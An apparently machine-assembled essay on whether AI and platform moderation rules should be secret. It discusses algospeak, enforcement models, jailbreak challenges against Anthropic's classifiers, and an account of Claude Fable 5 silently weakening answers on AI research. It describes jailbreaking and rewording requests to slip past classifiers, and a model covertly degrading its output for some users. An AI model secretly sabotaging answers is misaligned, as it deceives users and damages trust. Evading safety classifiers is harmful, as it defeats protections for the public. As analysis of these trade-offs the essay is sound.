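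All of these cases concern posts that people wrote. They show how someone could learn to keep quiet, but nobody counted the posts people decided not to write.

### The words TikTok users avoid

TikTok users worry more about forbidden words than forbidden groups. Many believe that the app removes videos containing certain words or "shadowbans" them by quietly showing them to fewer people, so they write "seggs" for "sex", "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", and "le$bean" for "lesbian". This coded language is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak".

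In June and July 2022, Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used coded language. To find participants, they compiled 70 coded terms, searched TikTok for videos containing them, and contacted 198 of the videos' creators. The interviewees had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and covered subjects such as sex education, racism, books and pole dancing.

Many of these users had learned TikTok's supposed limits by trial and error. One said TikTok suppressed a video about LGBTQ issues ten times before the eleventh attempt reached a wide audience. Another, who made educational videos about sexual assault, lost one that contained the word "harassment", apparently because the system misclassified it as harassment. A sex educator complained that TikTok removed a diagram of a vulva but left up hate speech and explicit material.

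The creators disagreed about which words were risky. One discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the subject. Another had come to think that even a video about liking the colour white would need a coded spelling. Several used coded language as a precaution in videos they believed broke no rule, and some whispered sensitive words in case TikTok was scanning the audio.

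The creators had some reason for their fears. Steen, Yurechko and Klug point out that TikTok had previously limited the reach of some LGBTQ, disabled and obese users who had broken no rule. The researchers' own searches also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the creators' guesses. TikTok had evidently learned three of the 70 terms, including "sewer slide" for "suicide", because searching for them brought up no videos, only a reminder of the guidelines or a helpline number.

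The interviews are less reliable as evidence of why TikTok removed particular videos. Creators could see that a video had disappeared or attracted few viewers, but not why. A video might do badly because another user reported it or people found it dull. A creator who blames a word, replaces it with code and then does better will believe the code worked, even if the improvement was luck.

The study also can't show how common such caution is, because it recruited only people who used coded language. It missed anyone who had dropped a subject altogether, who would be the clearest example of a chilling effect. The creators in the study stopped using certain words but kept talking. In an interview with Yates for the University of Illinois, the linguist Kendra Calhoun calls this "linguistic self-censorship".

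Even this milder form can make videos harder to find, since a teenager who searches for "sexual assault" may miss a video that refers to it only as "SA". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), which used language models instead of people, found that more heavily coded text was harder to detect but also harder to understand. A creator who codes too much of their language may get past the filter but lose part of the audience.

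Not every coded word is a sign of fear, though. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that people also use such spellings so that only certain users will understand them. Others use them out of habit. In *Dodging the algorithm*, a column in the student newspaper The DePaulia, the writer admits to using algospeak without noticing. The writer also claims that many users became more careful after American investors took control of TikTok in January 2026. The column gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, because people who have to guess at the rules may change their guesses when the owner changes.

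### Evasion or precaution?

Someone advertising pornography may write "seggs" to evade a rule, while a sex educator may write it in a permitted video to avoid being flagged by mistake. Steen, Yurechko and Klug mostly studied the second kind of user, because they excluded videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism.

Rule-breakers use similar methods. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that some players of the online game sent filtered messages again with altered spellings. Roblox replaces the offending words with hash marks, so players can see what to change without a published list of words. The feature that checked drafts on Reddit may likewise have taught some people to get past its filter without such a list.

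When lawful creators use coded words as a precaution, people who use them to evade the rules are harder to spot. Suppose that 1,000 videos contain the word "seggs", of which 950 are lawful jokes and lessons and 50 are advertisements for pornography. Only 5% of the videos break the rules, so the word is a poor clue to a violation. Now suppose TikTok announces that educational videos may say "sex", and the creators of 800 lawful videos believe it and return to the normal spelling. The 50 advertisements then make up 25% of the 200 videos that still use "seggs", which makes the word a much better clue.

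The advertisers could also return to "sex" and pretend to be teachers, as some people did with "breast cancer" on Facebook. Publication would then have helped them. The outcome depends on whether copying a permitted video is easier than inventing another code, and nobody has tested this.

TikTok can also respond to coded language by blocking the codes. Many of the creators had noticed that it eventually recognised their substitutes, so they invented new ones. Blocking the codes hurts lawful users as well as evaders, because a filter that catches "seggs" may still not distinguish a lesson from an advertisement.

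More detailed rules wouldn't by themselves have reassured these creators. TikTok already had published guidelines, and four of the 19 had studied them for clues. They complained that TikTok removed videos the guidelines allowed. To persuade them to use ordinary words again, TikTok would have to make fewer mistakes, or publish its error rate if the rate was lower than they feared.

### How much would publication add?

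EFF ridicules the idea that moderation would stop working if companies explained it. Its claim that no other major field accepts this excuse goes too far, since tax authorities don't reveal exactly how they choose which returns to audit, and banks don't publish what triggers a fraud alert. EFF is more convincing when it compares a creator who loses income to an unexplained rule with an employee whose boss won't describe the job.

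Secrecy may still reduce evasion, even though some users evade secret rules. Testing this would require comparing evasion under secret rules with evasion under similar published ones. TikTok hasn't published a list of penalised words that would allow such a comparison. Facebook's guidance and list both became public, but there is no known measurement of evasion before and after either was revealed.

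Publishing the rules mostly saves evaders time and failed attempts. A creator who needs eleven tries to post one video would save ten by knowing the rule in advance. The saving is small when another try takes a few minutes, and much larger when each failure could mean losing an established account. An exact list of blocked spellings would also save evaders far more attempts than a statement that sex education is allowed.

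Meta could measure the effect of publishing its list without publishing all of it. It could confirm the bans on a randomly chosen half of the groups that the US government has already named, and explain what users may say about them. Over the following months, it could compare how often each half's supporters returned under new accounts, and how many permitted posts mentioned each group. Extra accounts for the confirmed groups would show the harm from publication, and extra permitted posts would suggest that secrecy had deterred people from posting. The results might not apply to small groups that no government has named, for which Meta's argument for secrecy is strongest.

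## When secrecy about enforcement deters and when it fails

Meta's fear of helping its adversaries is one version of a general argument. People who know where enforcement is weak can break the rules there, while people who don't know must consider the average chance of getting caught. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this, and their models support secrecy only under certain conditions. Secrecy works best when penalties are heavy and nobody can safely test the system. When penalties are mild or another attempt takes almost no effort, secrecy achieves little and can even make a classifier less accurate.

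### Ten police officers on a hundred miles of road

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when police should reveal where they are. Suppose ten officers each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 15 from speeding on a mile but pays a fine if an officer is there. If the officers hide, the driver has a 10% chance of meeting one on any given mile, so the expected fine per mile is a tenth of the full fine.

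| Fine | Expected fine per mile if police hide | Miles without speeding if police hide | Miles without speeding if police announce their positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With a fine of 200, hiding the officers works far better. Drivers expect to lose 20 for every mile they speed, more than they would gain, so nobody speeds. If they knew the officers' positions, they would slow down for ten miles and speed on the other 90. With a fine of 100, hidden officers deter nobody, while announcing their positions prevents speeding on ten miles. The advantage switches at a fine of 150, when the expected fine equals the gain.

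The speed limit is public in both cases, and the police hide only how they enforce it. Likewise, anyone can read the American tax code, but the Internal Revenue Service uses a secret formula to choose which returns to audit, as *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (2024) notes. Lazear's model gives no reason to hide the limit itself. If drivers didn't know it, some would drive needlessly slowly and others would speed without realising.

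Drivers also differ in how much they gain. Suppose the fine is 100 and half of them gain 5 from speeding on a mile. Hidden police deter that half everywhere and prevent 50% of the speeding, while announced positions still prevent only 10%. But the drivers who gain 15 keep speeding. Similarly, an AI company that combines secrecy with mild penalties may deter someone idly testing the limits but not a determined poisoner, whom the company most wants to stop.

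The same reasoning applies to school testing, which was Lazear's main interest. Students who find learning difficult do best if the teacher announces exactly what the test will cover, because they would otherwise give up. More able students learn more when the teacher is less specific, because they study the whole subject in case any of it comes up.

Heavy fines look worse in this model once the police make mistakes. Suppose their radar wrongly accuses 5% of the lawful drivers it measures. With hidden police, a 10% chance of being measured on each mile and a fine of 200, a lawful driver expects to lose 0.1 × 0.05 × 200, or 1, per mile. If the journey is worth 2 a mile, the driver still goes. A driver who believes the radar is wrong 15% of the time expects to lose 3 a mile and stays at home, which is a chilling effect. Secrecy needs a heavy fine to work, but a heavier fine also increases the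 loss that lawful drivers expect from false accusations.

Police could publish the error rate of their speed radar and stay hidden, because speeding drivers couldn't use that figure to find the officers. A chatbot company could likewise publish its classifier's false positive rate and keep the classifier secret.

### Partial disclosure

A carefully vague message about enforcement can deter more people than either full disclosure or silence, as an example in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) shows. A driver will park illegally if the chance of a fine seems lower than one in three, and the city has enough inspectors to be nearby only a quarter of the time. If the city stays silent, the driver always parks illegally. If it truthfully tells the driver whether an inspector is nearby, it deters the driver a quarter of the time.

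The city can do better with two messages. Whenever an inspector is nearby, it announces that the risk is high. When no inspector is nearby, it announces a high risk two-thirds of the time and a risk "as usual" the rest of the time. The driver therefore hears "high" three-quarters of the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3). An inspector is nearby a third of those times, which is just enough to deter the driver.

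The vague warning doesn't deceive the driver, who knows how the city chooses its messages. It depends on a published rule for when the city will issue it, and the city loses its credibility if it breaks that rule. The city also has to know roughly how much risk the driver will accept, which an AI company would find hard to judge for millions of users.

The concentration of enforcement can matter more than its total amount. Hernández and Neeman cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City where doubling police patrols had almost no effect on street crime. A later experiment in Minneapolis doubled patrols only at the worst spots, some as small as a street corner, and total crime there fell by 6% to 13%. These results fit the idea that thinly spread enforcement may deter nobody.

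The parking model counts only illegal parking, so it leaves out the effect of deterrence on people who are doing nothing wrong. If a chatbot warned that it closely monitors questions about poisons, the warning would reach toxicology students as well as poisoners. A warning that deters three-quarters of poisoners could be bad policy if it also scares away many students, especially since students far outnumber poisoners.

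### Changing a request to pass a classifier

Drivers can only avoid the police, but someone who wants to pass a classifier can change its inputs. Researchers call this problem strategic classification, and the basic model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. A second player, Contestant, studies the classifier and can change their own features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so someone who would be rejected will change their features only if that costs less than 2. Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features.

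Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents who find out can fill an attic with unread books. The school could respond by ignoring books, or by requiring so many that only families who already had a good number would find it worth buying the rest.

Some features of spam are harder to fake because changing them would defeat the spammer's purpose. A spammer can easily rewrite a greeting, but a message meant to spread a malicious link is useless without it. Hardt and colleagues designed a classifier that accounts for how hard features are to change and tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only slightly, though the researchers simulated the gaming.

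Hardt and colleagues hoped to make public classifiers nearly as accurate as secret ones. They argue that secrecy is fragile because information can leak and outsiders can learn how a classifier works by watching whom it accepts. But they accept that a classifier may sometimes have to stay secret to perform well.

### The price of opacity

Hiding a classifier doesn't stop people from adapting to it, because they can adapt to their best guess. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, worked out what happens then. They define the price of opacity as

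err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the real classifier and f̂ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the classifier's error rate when people adapt to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they adapt to the real thing. If the price is positive, secrecy has made the classifier less accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a classifier can change a person's outcome only from acceptance to rejection. Secrecy therefore reduces errors if most of the people it affects are evaders, and adds errors if most are honest.

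A small example shows both possibilities. Suppose a chatbot's classifier gives each request a safety score out of 100 and allows those that reach a threshold. Users can raise their score by rewording the request or adding context. Each point takes 0.1 units of effort, so nobody will raise their score by 20 points or more. An evader starts at 45. An honest student starts at 55 in the first three rows of the table and at 62 in the last two.

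| Threshold | What users believe | Student | Evader | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | They know it is 70 | Goes from 55 to 70 and passes | Would need 25 points, so gives up | 0 of 2 |
| 70 | They guess 60 | Goes from 55 to 60 and fails | Goes from 45 to 60 and fails | 1 of 2 |
| 70 | They guess 80 | Would need 25 points, so gives up | Would need 35 points, so gives up | 1 of 2 |
| 60 | They know it is 60 | Passes at 62 without changing anything | Goes from 45 to 60 and passes | 1 of 2 |
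| 60 | They guess 55 | Passes at 62 without changing anything | Goes from 45 to 55 and fails | 0 of 2 |

With the threshold at 70, secrecy blocks the student and has no benefit, because the evader would have failed anyway, so the price of opacity is 0.5. When both users guess 80, the student could have passed but believes it isn't worth trying, which is the closest this model comes to a chilling effect. With the threshold at 60, the student passes without any effort and secrecy hurts only the evader, so the price of opacity is −0.5.

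Secrecy is least harmful when honest people can get past the classifier by asking questions as they normally would. If the classifier is so strict that a student has to explain why they are asking, the student needs to know that an explanation will help. A company has a stronger case for keeping its threshold secret if its classifier rarely blocks harmless questions.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated an opaque lender using 20,222 real loan requests from the website Prosper. Applicants tried to work out the lender's classifier from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few results, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. When applicants had very little information, roughly half of the creditworthy ones missed an approval they would have received from an open classifier.

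Applicants with few contacts were at a particular disadvantage. One simulated applicant would have received a loan with her true figures. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her figures to suit what she thought the lender wanted, and the lender turned her down. Chinese journalists who drew the wrong lesson from a colleague's punishment also had to infer a rule from a few cases.

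The results depend on the lender designing its classifier for applicants who knew exactly how it worked, and then hiding it from them. A lender that could predict applicants' mistaken guesses could design for those instead. Ghalme and colleagues also found an artificial population in which secrecy consistently improved accuracy. Their work shows that hiding a classifier doesn't always protect it, but not that publishing one is always better.

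### Penalties for getting caught

In these models, an evader who fails is no worse off than someone who never tried, apart from the cost of the attempt. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add a chance of detection and a penalty. Faking stops being worthwhile when

p × Δ ≥ D.

Here p is the chance of detection, and Δ is how much better off a person is if accepted than if caught. D is the rent, which is what the person gains by faking instead of taking the honest route, or instead of giving up if acceptance isn't worth taking the honest route.

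In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport their assets at a cost of 0.2. Misreporting saves 0.4, so if Δ is 2, a 20% chance of detection removes the advantage. At 5%, the applicant misreports. Raising the chance from 20% to 40% doesn't change the applicant's choice and only creates more chances to accuse honest people by mistake. Welfare in their model is therefore highest when checking is just strict enough to deter faking.

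They also find that a firm and a social planner would choose different penalties. People respond only to the chance of being checked (p) multiplied by the penalty (Δ), so rare checks with harsh penalties deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties because they let it run fewer checks, which cost money. A planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. An AI company is in between, since it loses a customer when it wrongly bans a student, but the student bears the loss of the coursework.

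In the model, people know the chance of detection and the penalty before they act, so it can't show whether hiding them would deter more. It does show how secrecy can undermine deterrence. If the lender raises its detection rate from 5% to 40% but applicants still believe it is 5%, the increase gives them no reason to stop faking. The lender will catch more of them but won't deter more. Hiding a detection rate makes more sense when people already think it is higher than it is.

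### What this means for categories, interpretations and thresholds

A chatbot's list of sensitive categories is like a speed limit. A poisoner already knows that a company won't want to help with poisoning, so reading that poisons are a restricted subject helps them very little. The list is more informative to a student, who may not have known whether the subject was restricted at all. Naming an obscure method could draw attention to a danger few people had heard of, but listing a broad category such as "chemical weapons" avoids this.

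Publishing interpretations is riskier, because examples show people which features of a request matter. The risk depends on how hard those features are to fake. Suppose a company announces that it answers questions about fatal doses if the user is a student. Anyone can claim to be a student, so the example helps evaders almost as much as it helps students. A company could more safely announce that it explains how colchicine damages the body but does not help anyone give it to a person secretly. A poisoner who copies the permitted question gets a textbook answer, not help with the poisoning. Companies can publish examples of this kind fairly safely. Examples that depend on who is asking are safer when the company can verify the user's identity or role, as Anthropic does in its verification programmes.

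The case for secrecy is strongest for detection, though a threshold alone is of little use to an evader. If a company announced that it blocks any request scoring above 0.7 for danger, neither the student nor the poisoner could use the number without knowing how their own request scored. An evader would benefit much more from seeing the score of every message or having a copy of the classifier to practise on, so those are the details most worth protecting.

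Even then, evaders can learn by trial and error, as TikTok creators did, unless failed attempts are penalized. Suppose every attempt carries a 10% chance of losing the account. Someone who needs seven attempts has about a 52% chance of being banned before they finish. But a student who innocently rewords and resends a blocked question twice has a 27% chance of being banned over the three attempts. A company could reduce the risk to innocent users by counting a few similar questions as one attempt, and by telling users that it does.

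Withholding notice also denies evaders this feedback, which may be one reason to use hidden limits like those on Claude Fable 5. The student loses the same information and is less likely than an evader to look for signs of a restriction.

### Anthropic's public challenge in 2025

These models don't show how much people can achieve when they know what a company forbids but not how it detects violations. Anthropic has tested this with its constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

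Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of the system by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Nobody found one, partly because the prototype was so strict that it also refused too many harmless questions for ordinary use.

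Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

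The participants had the exact forbidden questions, which gave them far more detail about the rule than any published category would. They also knew the classifiers' general design, which Anthropic had described in a paper, but they couldn't inspect the classifiers themselves. Defeating the classifiers still took thousands of hours, which suggests that knowing what a company forbids doesn't make its safeguards easy to get past. But people did defeat them, so secrecy about the internals wasn't enough on its own.

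In some ways, the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and updated the system. Participants were also invited, and presumably had no reason to fear a ban. In Lazear's terms, the police were hidden but the fine was close to zero, and secrecy should deter least under those conditions.

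The software developer Simon Willison criticised Anthropic's first test for counting only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Someone who wants to make one weapon doesn't need a method that works on every question. The results of the public challenge support this criticism. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first of the eight questions, the same as the total number of participants. Anthropic may have counted only people who passed that question as participants, but hundreds of people still got at least one answer.

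Every participant in the challenge knew the questions, so the results can't show how much knowing the forbidden categories helped. This is the most important gap for deciding what to publish. A comparison group that didn't know the categories would be hard to create, because people can't try to extract forbidden information without some idea of what is forbidden. Anthropic could instead give everyone the same questions and show half the participants its full list of allowed and disallowed content. If both halves needed about the same number of hours to extract the information, publishing the list would seem fairly safe. Another group could see the classifier's score for each message, which would measure how much secrecy about detection helps.

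A test like this would still measure only one side of the problem, because the participants were trying to break the system for money. It would not show how secrecy affects a student deciding whether to ask an awkward question.

### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept testing the earlier design after the challenge and found more weaknesses. The paper counts a break as serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

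| Version tested | Messages from testers | Serious breaks | Serious breaks per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheaper redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

Four of the 13 breaks in the earlier design worked on all eight questions, and took testers an average of 27 hours to find. The first redesign had one such break, which took 100 hours. No tester in the bounty programme found one for the cheaper redesign, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A system that one group of testers fails to break may still fail against a more skilled group.

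Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's system, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system described in 2025. The improvement came from better classifiers, and testers still knew the subject and the target questions. Anthropic therefore made the system harder to break and less likely to interrupt ordinary users without hiding what it screened for.

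The lower rate is good news for most users, but a toxicology student can't learn much from it. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 requests in a million. If 1,000 of the million were about toxic chemicals and all 500 flagged requests were among them, the system would have stopped half of them. The true share could be far smaller, and some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. Anthropic could run a set of ordinary toxicology questions through the classifiers and publish how many they block, which would give the student a reasonable estimate of p.

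## Anthropic's hidden and visible limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with four new kinds of limit. Three were visible, so users saw when a weaker model had answered. The fourth, which Anthropic also announced, weakened Fable's help with building advanced AI systems without telling users when it applied. AI researchers objected that they could no longer tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one. About two days after announcing the limit, Anthropic made it visible and warned that it might flag more harmless requests as a result. Many people complained about both the visible and the hidden limits, but there is no known measurement of whether either kind stopped anyone from asking a lawful question.

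### What Anthropic announced on 9 June

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, had some safeguards removed. Fable 5, for everyone else, had classifiers for three areas that Anthropic described in its launch post: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's output to train a rival. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

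The launch post didn't mention the fourth area, which Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. Fable would give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company wanted a safeguard that would also work on people willing to break the terms. It also feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with fewer precautions.

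Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers that engineers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small part of the model through further training. With any of these methods, Fable would still answer, and the answer could look ordinary.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This would reassure most users but not AI developers. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening Claude's responses to 30% of their requests. Companies that build AI probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share, but the share could still be many times 0.03%.

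Anthropic had therefore published the rule, a few examples of how it interpreted the rule, and the consequence. It withheld only whether it had applied the rule to a given answer. Fable's users knew that Anthropic was weakening some answers but not which ones, whereas DeepSeek's users had no reason to suspect that words were missing from its answers, and so no reason to be afraid.

### A poor answer or a spoiled one?

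Suppose Fable answers 5% of hard programming questions poorly because of its own limits, and always answers poorly when Anthropic weakens it. If Anthropic weakens 0.03% of a user's requests, which is the average rate, there is about a 0.6% chance that a given poor answer is deliberate. The chance rises to about 90% for someone in an organisation where Anthropic weakens 30% of requests. Researchers who don't know which group they are in can't tell whether to rephrase the question, try another model or conclude that their idea doesn't work. If Anthropic disclosed every intervention when it happened, they could attribute any poor answer that came without a notice to Fable's own limits.

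Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made this objection at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI", and felt unable to trust Fable with building models. Lambert found the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used the same kind of classifier for AI research. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

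Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). People who suspect a commercial motive behind one restriction may also stop believing Anthropic's reasons for its other safety rules.

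Other critics cared more about the restriction than about the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked that Fable would turn "a bit dumb" when someone studying Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of the work. The hidden limit targeted work on large language models, so it probably affected little medical research. The visible limits on biology were a much bigger obstacle to people in that field.

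### Anthropic's reasons and the reversal

When Anthropic reversed its decision to make the safeguard invisible, it explained that decision in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Each notice also gives evaders feedback, so the company has to block a wider range of similar requests to compensate. With an invisible safeguard, Anthropic could target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

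Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and supports many of Anthropic's restrictions, accepted this reasoning but still thought the decision was a serious mistake. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he argued that secretly weakening responses to 0.03% of requests would be more disruptive than openly redirecting 0.3% of them if the secrecy made people worry about 3%.

Out of a million requests, the hidden limit would weaken the answers to 300 and leave users worrying about 30,000, while the visible limit would redirect 3,000. If a weakened answer is as bad as a redirected request, the hidden limit does more harm once each worry is about a tenth as bad as a redirect. The 3% figure for worry is only an illustration, since nobody surveyed users, and some would have worried about a visible limit too. But Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% did not include worry.

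Anthropic quickly reversed its decision and apologised, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. In its revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritised robustness and coverage so that it could launch sooner, and promises to make the classifiers more precise later.

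The revised card also describes how early prototypes of the hidden limit made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning. Anthropic monitored the model for signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched. The original passage, as Mowshowitz quotes it, states that the company expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond the intended one. But if the launched version had caused similar failures in unrelated work, users would have had no notice of the limit to help them trace the cause.

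Critics disagreed about how much the reversal fixed. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Mowshowitz and Ball considered the matter mostly solved, and Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company's training inhibits some answers in ways users can't see. Nobody is notified when training has made a model worse at something, but Anthropic had told one profession that it would deliberately weaken answers to their questions, which gave them a much more specific reason for suspicion.

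### The safety margin

Fable's visible limits soon became stricter. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version of the model. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July.

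According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon technique exposed no special abilities, since every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

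Anthropic also explained that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful ones score 70 or more. If the company blocks only those, an attacker whose request scores 75 can get through by rewording it to score 65. Blocking everything from 50 upwards would stop the reworded request, but it would also block every harmless question that scores between 50 and 69.

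The safety margin helps explain why a blocked request does not necessarily violate Anthropic's usage policy. But when Claude Code, the company's programming tool, blocked a school biology question about natural selection in giraffes, the error message read that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Someone who saw only that message might well worry about their account.

### A test with 120 exam questions

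The giraffe question comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small June test published anonymously on a site called seconds0. The test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and put each to Fable 5 separately through Claude Code. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions.

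| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, half of which were close to biology or chemistry. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback, because most people use Fable for other things. The rates for each subject are more useful, because they show that a biology student could expect a block on almost every question and an economics student on hardly any.

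The blocks that the author describes as a misfire mostly reflect a restriction Anthropic announced at launch, when it said most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. The test therefore mostly measured how broad that restriction was, not how often the classifier made a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, though the result for a student is the same either way.

The figures are also imprecise because each subject had only 15 questions. A result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%, and a result of zero is compatible with a rate as high as about 22%. The cybersecurity classifier may block some textbook questions that this test missed, and the gap between biology and virology could be chance. The author tried only one tool and used the first questions in each set instead of a random sample. The author also warned that Anthropic could change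 the classifier at any time, but anyone can repeat the test.

### The August revision for biology

On 6 August Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier. In the company's own testing, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the blocking had become a running joke by August, and users had reported sessions that stopped mid-task.

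To narrow the restriction, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train the classifier. It described harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

The announcement makes the boundary clearer than before. Fable can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology in an educational context, and it gives healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. But Anthropic described its new rules without reproducing them, so users can't see how it treats a question that falls under both an allowed and a restricted topic. The colchicine question does, because a student who asks why the symptoms take hours to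 appear is learning biology and asking about toxicology.

The 85% reduction is relative to how much Anthropic blocked before. If the old classifier caught 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would catch about 14. Some of those would be the dual-use research that Anthropic means to restrict, and others would be harmless questions inside the safety margin. A student would need to know how many are in each group.

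This uncertainty matters less when the consequence is mild and visible. Suppose the answer is worth 1 to the student, and getting it from Opus instead of Fable reduces that value by 0.2 because of delay and lower quality. The student should still ask, even if a fallback is certain. They may hesitate if they suspect a flag also counts against their account, and a notice that mentions only the change of model doesn't rule that out.

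### What users can find out now

Anthropic now lists the restricted subjects on a help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later versions Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The four areas have changed as follows:

| Area | At launch on 9 June 2026 | Current treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 for offensive techniques |
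| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 for most requests | Visible fallback to Opus 5 for much dual-use work |
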